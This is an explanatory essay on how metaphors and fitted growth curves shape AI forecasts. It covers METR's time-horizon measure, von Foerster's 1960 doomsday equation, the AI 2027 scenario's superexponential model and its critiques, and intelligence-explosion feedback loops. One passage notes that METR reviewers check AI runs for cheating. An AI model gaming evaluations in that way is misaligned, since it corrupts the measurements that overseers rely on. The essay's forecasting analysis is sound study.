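# Metaphors and analogies for AI progress, and what they are worth in forecasting

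## How a comparison becomes a forecast

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare its progress to something familiar, such as an explosion, a wall, rising water or a new industrial revolution. These comparisons make a technical subject easier to picture. They also affect forecasts, because each implies something about how fast progress will go and where it will stop. For example, the sentence "AI is getting better at software work" could be rewritten to say that AI is nearing a wall, a singularity or an ideal. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. An ideal is a standard of perfection that real systems approach but never meet.

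Suppose we want to forecast when an AI system will first be able to do any software project a skilled engineer could finish in a month. If progress hits a wall short of month-long projects, this never happens, and if the wall is well beyond them, it hardly affects the date. Under a singularity, the next doubling of ability might take twelve months and each later doubling half as long as the one before. Twelve months plus six plus three and so on never adds up to more than twenty-four, so the event arrives within two years no matter how many doublings it needs. If progress instead approaches an ideal, today's systems might fail at half of such projects and halve their failure rate every year. They would then succeed at 99% of the projects in under six years, but the event would never happen because their failure rate would never reach zero.

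People holding these three views could agree on every fact about today's systems. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that real disputes often look like this. They examined the debate over whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks) will transform society, and concluded that the two camps differ less over technical knowledge than over heuristics, metaphors and "folk theories", including the path each camp assumes technology follows in the long run. Their evidence is what prominent people have written, so it cannot show how much a forecaster's metaphor shapes the forecast and how much it only illustrates a view the forecaster already held.

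### Source, target and mapping

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, and the audience has to work out how the two are alike. Someone who draws an analogy explains the likeness part by part. "Comparison" here means either one. In a comparison, the familiar thing is the source, the thing it describes is the target, and the set of correspondences between them is the mapping.

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out structure-mapping theory, an influential account of mapping. In her theory, a good analogy carries over relations between things and drops most of their surface features. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. The relation "the lighter body orbits the heavier one" carries over, but the sun's heat and colour do not. People favour relations that are connected to each other, especially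 as causes and effects, over isolated ones. When they know of a relation in the source that they have not yet seen in the target, they guess that it holds in the target too.

A guess drawn from a comparison is a forecast when it concerns the future. Somebody who says AI will hit a wall is comparing AI research to a moving vehicle, and some obstacle, perhaps a shortage of training data, to the wall. They infer that AI progress will stop suddenly and completely, as a vehicle does when it hits a wall. But a shortage of data might only raise costs, or push researchers towards another method. Whether the obstacle would affect AI research as a wall affects a vehicle has to be tested separately.

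There is some evidence that comparisons influence judgment. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, review experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured rehabilitation over punishment more than people who read about crime as a "beast". They also asked almost 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like", and sorted the answers into 20 dominant metaphors, such as a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human likeness they implied, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. This is only a correlation, and people may choose "thief" because they already distrust AI. These metaphors also describe what AI is, while a forecaster needs one that describes how AI changes.

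### Three routes to a date

A comparison can lead to a forecast date by suggesting a curve, a reference class (the past cases whose record a forecaster uses to predict a new one), or what to measure and what level counts as the finish.

The American historian Henry Adams made a forecast by extending a curve more than a century ago. As Fisher and Severini recount, Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, announced a "Law of Acceleration", and extended it to human thought, which he believed moved as regularly as anything in physics. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". That did not happen. His date depended on thought following the same law as coal extraction, and he had no figures to show that it did.

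Calling AI a new industrial revolution suggests a reference class. The forecaster looks up how long steam engines and electric motors took to spread through factories, finds that they took decades, and expects AI to take decades too. Someone who thinks of AI as a new smartphone will look up a different record and expect years. The forecast depends mostly on the choice of reference class and uses no formula for growth.

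The phrase "human-level AI" sets matching human performance as the goal but leaves open how fast AI is approaching it. To get a date from the phrase, a forecaster has to turn that goal into a threshold, a level of performance stated precisely enough that people can observe and date when AI reaches it. For example, the forecaster would have to replace "as good as an engineer" with something like "completes half of these 200 tasks."

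A full forecast needs a quantity, its present value, a curve that specifies how fast it will change, and a threshold. Most comparisons supply one of the four, and the forecaster fills in the others, often without saying so.

### Four growth shapes

When people compare AI progress to something that moves or grows, one of four curves usually describes what they have in mind. Let y be the quantity the forecaster measures and t the time in years, with every curve starting at y = 1.

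- **Linear growth** adds the same amount every year: y = 1 + 0.1t.
- **Exponential growth** adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays fixed: y = e^(0.1t), which doubles about every 6.9 years.
- **An S-curve**, or sigmoid, starts out exponentially, slows after an inflection point and flattens under a ceiling: y = 10 / (1 + 9e^(−t/9)). The ceiling here is 10 and the inflection point comes at y = 5, just before year 20.
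- **Hyperbolic growth** has a doubling time that keeps shrinking: y = 10 / (10 − t). The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and the formula reaches infinity in year 10.

The curves differ in how their slope depends on the level already reached. A linear curve has the same slope at every level. An exponential curve's slope is proportional to the level. An S-curve's slope is proportional to the level times the share of room left under the ceiling, and a hyperbolic curve's slope is proportional to the square of the level.

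| | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Year 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Year 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Year 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Year 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 2.32 | 10.00 |
| Year 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | 5.06 | none |
| Year 40 | 5.00 | 54.60 | 9.04 | none |
| Reaches 8 in year | 70 | 20.8 | 32.3 | 8.8 |
| Reaches 12 in year | 110 | 24.8 | never | 9.2 |

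After two years the highest curve is only about 4% above the lowest, so a measurement error of a few per cent would hide the difference. Yet the forecast dates for reaching 8 range from year 9 to year 70. The choice of target matters just as much. Raising it from 8 to 12 delays the date by five months on the hyperbolic curve, four years on the exponential and forty years on the linear one, while the S-curve never reaches 12.

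An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches without touching. The S-curve has a horizontal asymptote, its ceiling, and the hyperbolic curve has a vertical one at year 10. That date is the hyperbolic curve's finite-time singularity, which is a property of the formula and not a predicted event. The exponential curve has no vertical asymptote because its value is finite on every date, however steep it looks. People who describe the singularity as exponential growth running into a vertical limit are therefore mixing up the exponential and hyperbolic curves.

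The forecast also depends on whether the curve describes one technology or a succession of them. According to Fisher and Severini's summary of his views, the inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, while successive technologies form ever steeper S-curves whose overall shape is exponential. Someone who shares that view need not change their long-range forecast when one method of building AI stops improving.

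### A measure in hours of human work

Comparing an AI system with a person at work makes it possible to measure AI progress in hours, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has built a widely shared chart this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

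The procedure begins with people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI system then tries every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the analysts next fit a curve to each system's results, with the human time along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. In simplified form the curve is

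P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is now the time a task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only half an hour. This curve also has an S shape, but its horizontal axis is task length. It describes one system at one moment, and has nothing to do with whether progress over the years will level off.

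It makes sense to measure task length because AI agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of an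 employee who knows the project.

METR plots each system's horizon against its release date and fits an exponential trend to the leading systems, though others dispute that choice of curve. The speed of the trend depends on the start date and the set of tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Moving from the old set of 170 tasks to the new set of 228 shortened the post-2023 and post-2024 doubling times by about a fifth each. METR has since corrected a fitting mistake that affected its measurements.

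In mid-January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what it would be at the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave her somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Growth was still exponential, as she had assumed, but her doubling time was too long.

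### The reading in November 2026

By then the tasks behind the chart were becoming too short to measure the newest models. Cotra noted that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, which is the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast, though her forecast was for a different set of tasks.

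A month of work, counted as four weeks, is two doublings from there. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the 50% horizon reaches a month around the middle of 2027. At the long-run pace of 196 days per doubling, it does so around the end of that year. Both dates are for 50% success on tasks like METR's, which is a far easier standard to meet than "any project an engineer could finish in a month".

The pace in that calculation is better supported than the starting point. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, and even in January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts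 raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3. Abler people may also have taken on the harder tasks, an untested bias that could alter the doubling time as well.

The hours also may not form a true scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that AI capability has any such scale.

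METR's new tasks also include work that requires judgment, where no program can check the answer, and models do worse on these tasks. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use. Staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier. With so few judgment tasks, METR has little basis for predicting how fast models will improve on them.

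Models also score lower on everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The writer Ramez Naam, whose figures Faisal relays, used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons for real tasks at 80% success. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Each gap is a little over five doublings. Even if horizons on real work were growing as fast as those on METR's tasks, a forecaster interested in real work would have to add about a year and a half to any date read off the chart.

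## The singularity as a date on a curve

The hyperbolic curve in the earlier table reaches infinity in year 10. A short calculation produces that date, and forecasters have used the same calculation to put the singularity on a calendar. (Other writers use the word for a limit on what anyone can foresee, which needs no curve.)

### How a growth law produces a date

Let A be the quantity that grows, and suppose its speed of growth depends on how much of it there already is:

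dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the increase per year, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly growth depends on the current level. An r of 1 gives exponential growth, and an r of 2 gives the hyperbolic curve in the earlier table.

To solve the equation for r above 1, divide both sides by A^r and integrate from a starting value A₀ at time zero. The result is

1/A^(r−1) = 1/A₀^(r−1) − (r−1)kt

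The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so on some definite date it reaches zero. The left-hand side can only be zero if A is infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the date:

T = 1 / ((r−1)kA₀^(r−1))

The initial percentage growth rate, g, is kA₀^(r−1), so the formula simplifies to T = 1/((r−1)g). Mathematicians call a finite-time singularity like this a pole.

When r is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt), which never reaches infinity. The table starts all four cases at A = 1 with growth of 10% a year.

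| r | Years until the pole | A after ten years | Share of the remaining time that the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | no pole | 2.72 | none remaining to share |
| 1.1 | 100 | 2.87 | 7% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 4.00 | 29% |
| 2 | 10 | infinite | 50% |

After ten years, the values in the first two rows differ by about 5%, even though only one of the curves has a pole. As the last column shows, each doubling on a curve with a pole takes up a fixed share of the remaining time.

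### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind was about world population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the population at dates from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve rises to infinity at a finite date.

Their reasoning started from other species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth and the population levels off. People can communicate and cooperate, and the three researchers guessed that for them the effect runs the other way: a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster per head. That is the equation above with r greater than 1. The data gave an r of about 2.01, and the formula

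N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is world population and τ is the number of years left before the pole. The estimates typically strayed from the curve by about 7%. The pole came out at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years.

The decimal does fall in mid-November, but with an error of 5.5 years the day means nothing. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact date was a joke. The press played along, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to warn of extinction, using equations instead of a mystic's revelation.

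The next table compares the formula with what happened. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives the years in which population reached one, two, four and eight billion. The 1960 figure comes from Gibbs, and the October 2026 figure comes from DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
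| 1926 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 |

A month before the pole, the formula gave roughly 250 times the actual population. But for decades after publication it looked very accurate, and if anything too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists follow-up articles in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the pole. According to the tutorial *End of the world in 2026?*, the data diverged from the curve around 2000.

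Long before that, though, the growth rate showed that the formula was failing. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that global population growth peaked in the 1960s. With r near 2, each doubling should take about half the time left before the singularity. In 1974 there were 52 years left, so the next doubling should have taken about 26. Hart notes that it took 48, exactly as long as the previous one. Growth had slowed from hyperbolic to close to exponential while the population was still larger than the formula predicted.

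The forecast fails even within its stated error of 5.5 years. If the pole were at the late end of that range, in 2032, and the other constants were unchanged, the formula would still give about 33 billion people in November 2026. The range measured how precisely the data fixed the date, assuming the formula was right. It left out the chance that the formula would stop being right, which was the error that mattered.

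Von Foerster and colleagues defended the formula by calculating that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 they needed to extend the curve only 4% beyond their last data point. That is a short extrapolation in years but not in doublings, because the fitted curve doubles about five times over almost two thousand years of data and infinitely many times in the remaining 4%.

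### Did they mean it?

*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) defends von Foerster and his coauthors. Rocha discussed the work with von Foerster and recalls it as a tongue-in-cheek way of arguing that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and that humanity should limit population growth before finite resources did.

The 1960 text mostly supports him. Its subtitle makes the date conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. Its last part calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism like a thermostat that would hold population at a chosen level. The authors thought this would be extraordinarily hard to build, and worked out that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. Hart reports that roughly this happened. Women had about five children on average in 1960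 and have about 2.2 now, and annual births per thousand people fell from 32 to 16.

Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation indeed has no term for this, but the complaint is rather unfair to the essay around it. That defence has limits, because von Foerster and his two co-authors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep everyone fed for at least three more generations. The graph looks the same whether it is meant as a warning of what happens if nothing slows growth or as a forecast that nothing will. The three were evidently aware of the distinction, since in 1962 they published a follow-up in *Science* called "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

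### The same curve for the economy

Economists have found similar curves in the long history of output. In 1993 Michael Kremer published a study of population since one million BC, using a model in which more people produce more ideas, and the resulting technology supports more people. He found that for most of that history population grew faster when it was larger, but that this pattern broke down in the late twentieth century. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treats that breakdown as the cancellation of the singularity, because growth in technology had depended on growth in population. He adds that AI might restore the pattern by letting money buy researchers directly.

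David Roodman fitted a model, with random shocks, to about twelve thousand years of gross world product, and reported in 2020 that its median path reached infinity in 2047. That is twenty years later than the date von Foerster published in 1960, but it comes from the same kind of formula. Both formulas fit the most recent data worst, and those are the data a forecaster would most like to match. Economic growth in recent decades had been slower than Roodman's model predicted, much as population growth had been slower than von Foerster's predicted.

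William Nordhaus looked for other signs we should see if an economic singularity were approaching, such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and in the version published in 2021 he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI systems, so the result is weak evidence about the present decade. His method is more valuable than the result because it tests several consequences of the hypothesis, whereas fitting a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date relies on the shape of a single data series.

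### A Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026, Pedersen's tongue-in-cheek *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* applied the procedure to AI, complete with a countdown clock. It fitted a hyperbola, y = k/(T − t) + c, to each of five series: scores on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

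The joke contains a good piece of statistics. Searching for the single date T that best fits all five series together always gives the latest date the search allows, because a hyperbola whose pole is very far away is almost a straight line, and straight lines fit most of these data well. The resulting singularity date therefore reflects only the limit of the search. Pedersen instead searched each series separately for a finite T at which the fit was better than at both earlier and later dates.

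Only the count of papers passed the test, and its fitted curve goes to infinity on a Tuesday in 2034. Removing that series sends the date to the edge of the search range again, while removing any other leaves it unchanged. When a reader found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond. He concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was accelerating.

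The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first, because the MMLU, price and Copilot series could hardly have detected acceleration in the machines. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could never have shown a pole, whatever the underlying ability was doing. The prices were entered as logarithms, so a straight line through them means exponential growth. The Copilot series had two data points, and a curve with two adjustable constants will go through any two points.

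### Time horizons and a mismatched comparison

METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, which makes it a fairer test. In 2025, after METR had added GPT-5 to its chart, one analyst fitted the horizons with a curve borrowed from physics. Near a phase transition, some properties of a material grow as a power of the distance to the critical point. Put a date in place of the critical point and the formula becomes

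H = C / (T − t)^q

where H is the horizon, C a constant and T the date of the pole. This is the solution of dA/dt = kA^r again, with q equal to 1/(r−1). The analyst reported that it fitted much better than an exponential. The pole fell on 6 November 2025 for q = 1, on 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and on 15 November 2026 for q = 3.

A second analyst read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in hours, but the exponential by minimising errors in the *logarithm* of hours. Fitting in logarithms reduces percentage errors, so it matches the tiny early horizons closely even if that means missing a long one by an hour. The code then scored both curves in hours, so the exponential lost. When the second analyst refitted the exponential in hours, its total error was 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. With both curves fitted in logarithms, the exponential won by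 a wide margin. The first analyst agreed and corrected the post.

In the original results, the fit kept improving as q rose, all the way to q = 40. A large q means an r barely above 1, and at q = 40, r is 1.025, which makes the curve very nearly an ordinary exponential. Each extra unit of q also moved the pole about six and a half months later, so q = 40 would have put it somewhere in the mid-2040s. The analyst gave two reasons for keeping q small. Exponents in physical systems are usually close to 1, and the analyst also required the pole to come no more than a few months after the horizon reached one month, which ruled out values above 3. The early dates therefore depended on these two assumptions, and later dates fit the data better.

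All three dates have now passed and the longest horizon is still finite, which rules out those three curves but not every curve with a pole. The second analyst also found that a double exponential, which grows faster than an exponential but has no pole, fitted almost as well, and so did an S-curve. These curves differ most at the newest points, which are also the hardest to measure, as Cotra found with Opus 4.6.

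### AI 2027 and the shrinking doubling

The most influential pole in AI forecasting, meaning a date at which a curve goes to infinity, appears in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They called 2027 their single most likely year at publication, though their medians were somewhat later. A supplement estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", and one of its methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon at 80% success.

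The supplement's authors gave roughly equal weight to an exponential curve and to one they called superexponential, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in early 2025 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The second then takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for n doublings is a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

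As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero and the total approaches 45 months. So the formula fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years, with the pole around the end of 2028. This is the same growth law, with r at about 1.15.

One forecaster thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about six weeks of work, and the other thought it needed ten years of work.

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
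|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Any length at all | unlimited | never | 45 months |

Disagreement about thresholds moves the forecast date by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The date on the second curve depends far more on the assumed 10% than on what AI must be able to do. The curve's pole, the point where it goes to infinity, comes at the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling shrinks. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, a shrinkage of 5% puts the pole 90 months out, and 15% puts it 30 months out.

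In mid-2025 a computational physicist went through the model's code and published a long critique, noting that the 10% had little evidence behind it and that the first version of the simulation treated it as certain. The starting horizon also had little effect on the forecast. Someone had rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times too short, and the median date for a superhuman coder still came out at 2035. The critic also showed that a rival formula with the same number of adjustable constants fitted METR's data equally well, although by 2030 one curve reached infinity and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

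Another objection was to the model's assumption that AI would speed up AI research by a growing factor, whichever curve was used. Applied to earlier years, this assumption implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. A further objection was that a graph the authors had circulated as a picture of the forecast did not come from the model and used a shrinkage of 15%.

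The authors accepted several of these points, promised corrections and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph should have had a clearer label. They did not agree that the errors invalidated their conclusion, and still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility.

They also defended the idea of an infinite horizon, which is more reasonable than it sounds. If AI can become better than people at everything, it will match them on tasks of every length, provided it gets proportionally more time for longer ones, so no finite horizon would describe it. The critic replied that a task of a thousand work-years at 80% reliability is already beyond anything we would call coding, and that an infinite one is meaningless. Much of this disagreement depends on how the horizon is defined. METR measures how often the AI succeeds, regardless of how well a person would have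 done, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. An AI that beat every human at every length could therefore still have a finite horizon on METR's measure. Its horizon would be infinite if the test were whether it did better than a person. The case for a pole is much stronger if the horizon is defined by comparison with people, but the data come from METR's measure.

A separate objection, that the curve rises implausibly fast near the pole, seems harder to answer. There, the horizon goes from one thousand work-years to ten thousand in about five weeks. Even if AI will eventually manage tasks of any length, that does not explain how developers could train and test a much better model that quickly.

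### The forecast after the criticism

At the end of 2025 the authors released a new model, which kept faster-than-exponential growth as an option. Its dates for the full automation of coding were three to five years later than before. The authors attributed most of that change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence about AI.

Forecasters then returned to giving dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines a company as having an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

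By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were openly unhappy with basing forecasts on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement over the curve's shape can lead to "vastly different predictions". They added two measures, company revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers, and preferred the second.

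Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before this update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of one arriving before 2029.

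The forecasters changed their minds because of an estimate from METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this estimate puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The forecast is now back near its original year, but it is based on an observed speed-up, though one that is still very uncertain. In 2025, a good part of the probability given to early dates came from a curve that had to reach infinity by a fixed date.

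### Where a formula has to stop

If a formula has a pole, a date at which its value becomes infinite, a forecaster can be sure that it will fail before then, because real quantities stay finite. Anyone in 1960 could have said with confidence that von Foerster's equation would fail by 2026, whatever people did about birth rates.

This is a weak limit, and asking when the formula predicts something physically impossible barely tightens it. If the physical limit for population is one person per square metre of land, the formula reaches it about eleven hours before the pole. Actual growth left the hyperbolic path some fifty years earlier, for reasons that had nothing to do with space. Pedersen says of his own date that the system either breaks through into something new or levels off, and we can't tell from the equation which will happen.

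It is more useful to check whether growth is still on course to become infinite on the predicted date. A forecaster can do this years in advance, because the doubling time should fall in proportion to the time left. On the AI 2027 curve, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months in early 2025 and falls by a tenth of a month every month, so after some 20 months, in November 2026, it should have been about 2.5 months. Faisal relays a figure of 3.6 months for the newest systems, so the doubling time has fallen, but by less than half as much as the curve required.

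The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and different success rates. It also shows that a small change in the doubling time can move the pole by years. If the doubling time fell from 4.5 months to 3.6 and keeps falling at that pace, the pole moves from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2033. If it started at 4.0 months, the pole is in late 2041, and if it was 3.6 months all along, there is no pole.

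## The intelligence explosion as a feedback loop

A fitted curve can show that progress is speeding up without showing why. The idea of an intelligence explosion would explain the acceleration as a feedback loop, in which AI helps people build better AI, which then helps them more. To forecast from this, we need to know how much each cycle improves AI and how long it takes.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, reprints the passage. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human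 intelligence far behind.

Good's argument is persuasive for one step, in which a machine that is better than people at design builds a better machine. An explosion requires that step to repeat without the gains shrinking too fast. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by 10%, the next by 1%, the next by 0.1%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 11%. Good also didn't say how long each machine would take to design, so his argument doesn't predict when an explosion would happen.

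I. J. Good's machine surpasses every human intellectually before the loop begins. Researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for a wider range of cases, including ones where AI does a small part of the work of improving AI and people do the rest.

### Four pictures of the loop

The word "explosion" compares AI research to an explosive such as gunpowder. Heat from the burning part ignites the part next to it, which releases more heat. Applied to AI, the comparison implies that progress will speed up further progress until it is too fast for anyone to react. Real explosions end when the fuel runs out, but people who use the image for AI rarely say what the fuel is.

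The word "takeoff" implies a threshold. An aircraft gathers speed along the runway and leaves the ground once it is fast enough. In AI, the runway stands for the period when people do most of the research, and takeoff begins when AI can continue the research without them. The word doesn't imply a particular duration, since forecasters speak of both slow and fast takeoffs. It also doesn't describe a feedback loop, because climbing doesn't make an aircraft's engines more powerful.

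A microphone near a loudspeaker forms a feedback loop. The speaker plays what the microphone picks up, the microphone picks up the louder sound, and the volume climbs to a howl. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this happens in steps. With the microphone 30 metres away, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In this analogy, the gain and delay are fixed, and the howl stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

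The nuclear chain reaction is the most exact of the four, because physicists describe it with two numbers. The multiplication factor, m, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The generation time, T, is how long that takes. After time t, the reaction has grown by a factor of m^(t/T). The reaction dies out if m is below 1, holds steady if m is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if m is above 1.

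How fast a chain reaction grows depends on both the multiplication factor m and the length of a generation. If m is 2 and a generation takes ten nanoseconds, eighty generations multiply the reaction by about a trillion trillion in less than a millionth of a second. If a generation took three months, the same growth would take twenty years, which is too slow to call an explosion.

The comparison fails on the point Good cared about most. A neutron from the eightieth generation is no better at splitting atoms than one from the first, so m and T stay constant and the growth is only exponential. If each generation of AI is better at research than the last, it might make bigger improvements or make them sooner, and these two possibilities have very different consequences.

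### When research speeds itself up

Several recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and measures what economists call stepping on toes, where researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β is above zero and measures fishing out, where people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort.

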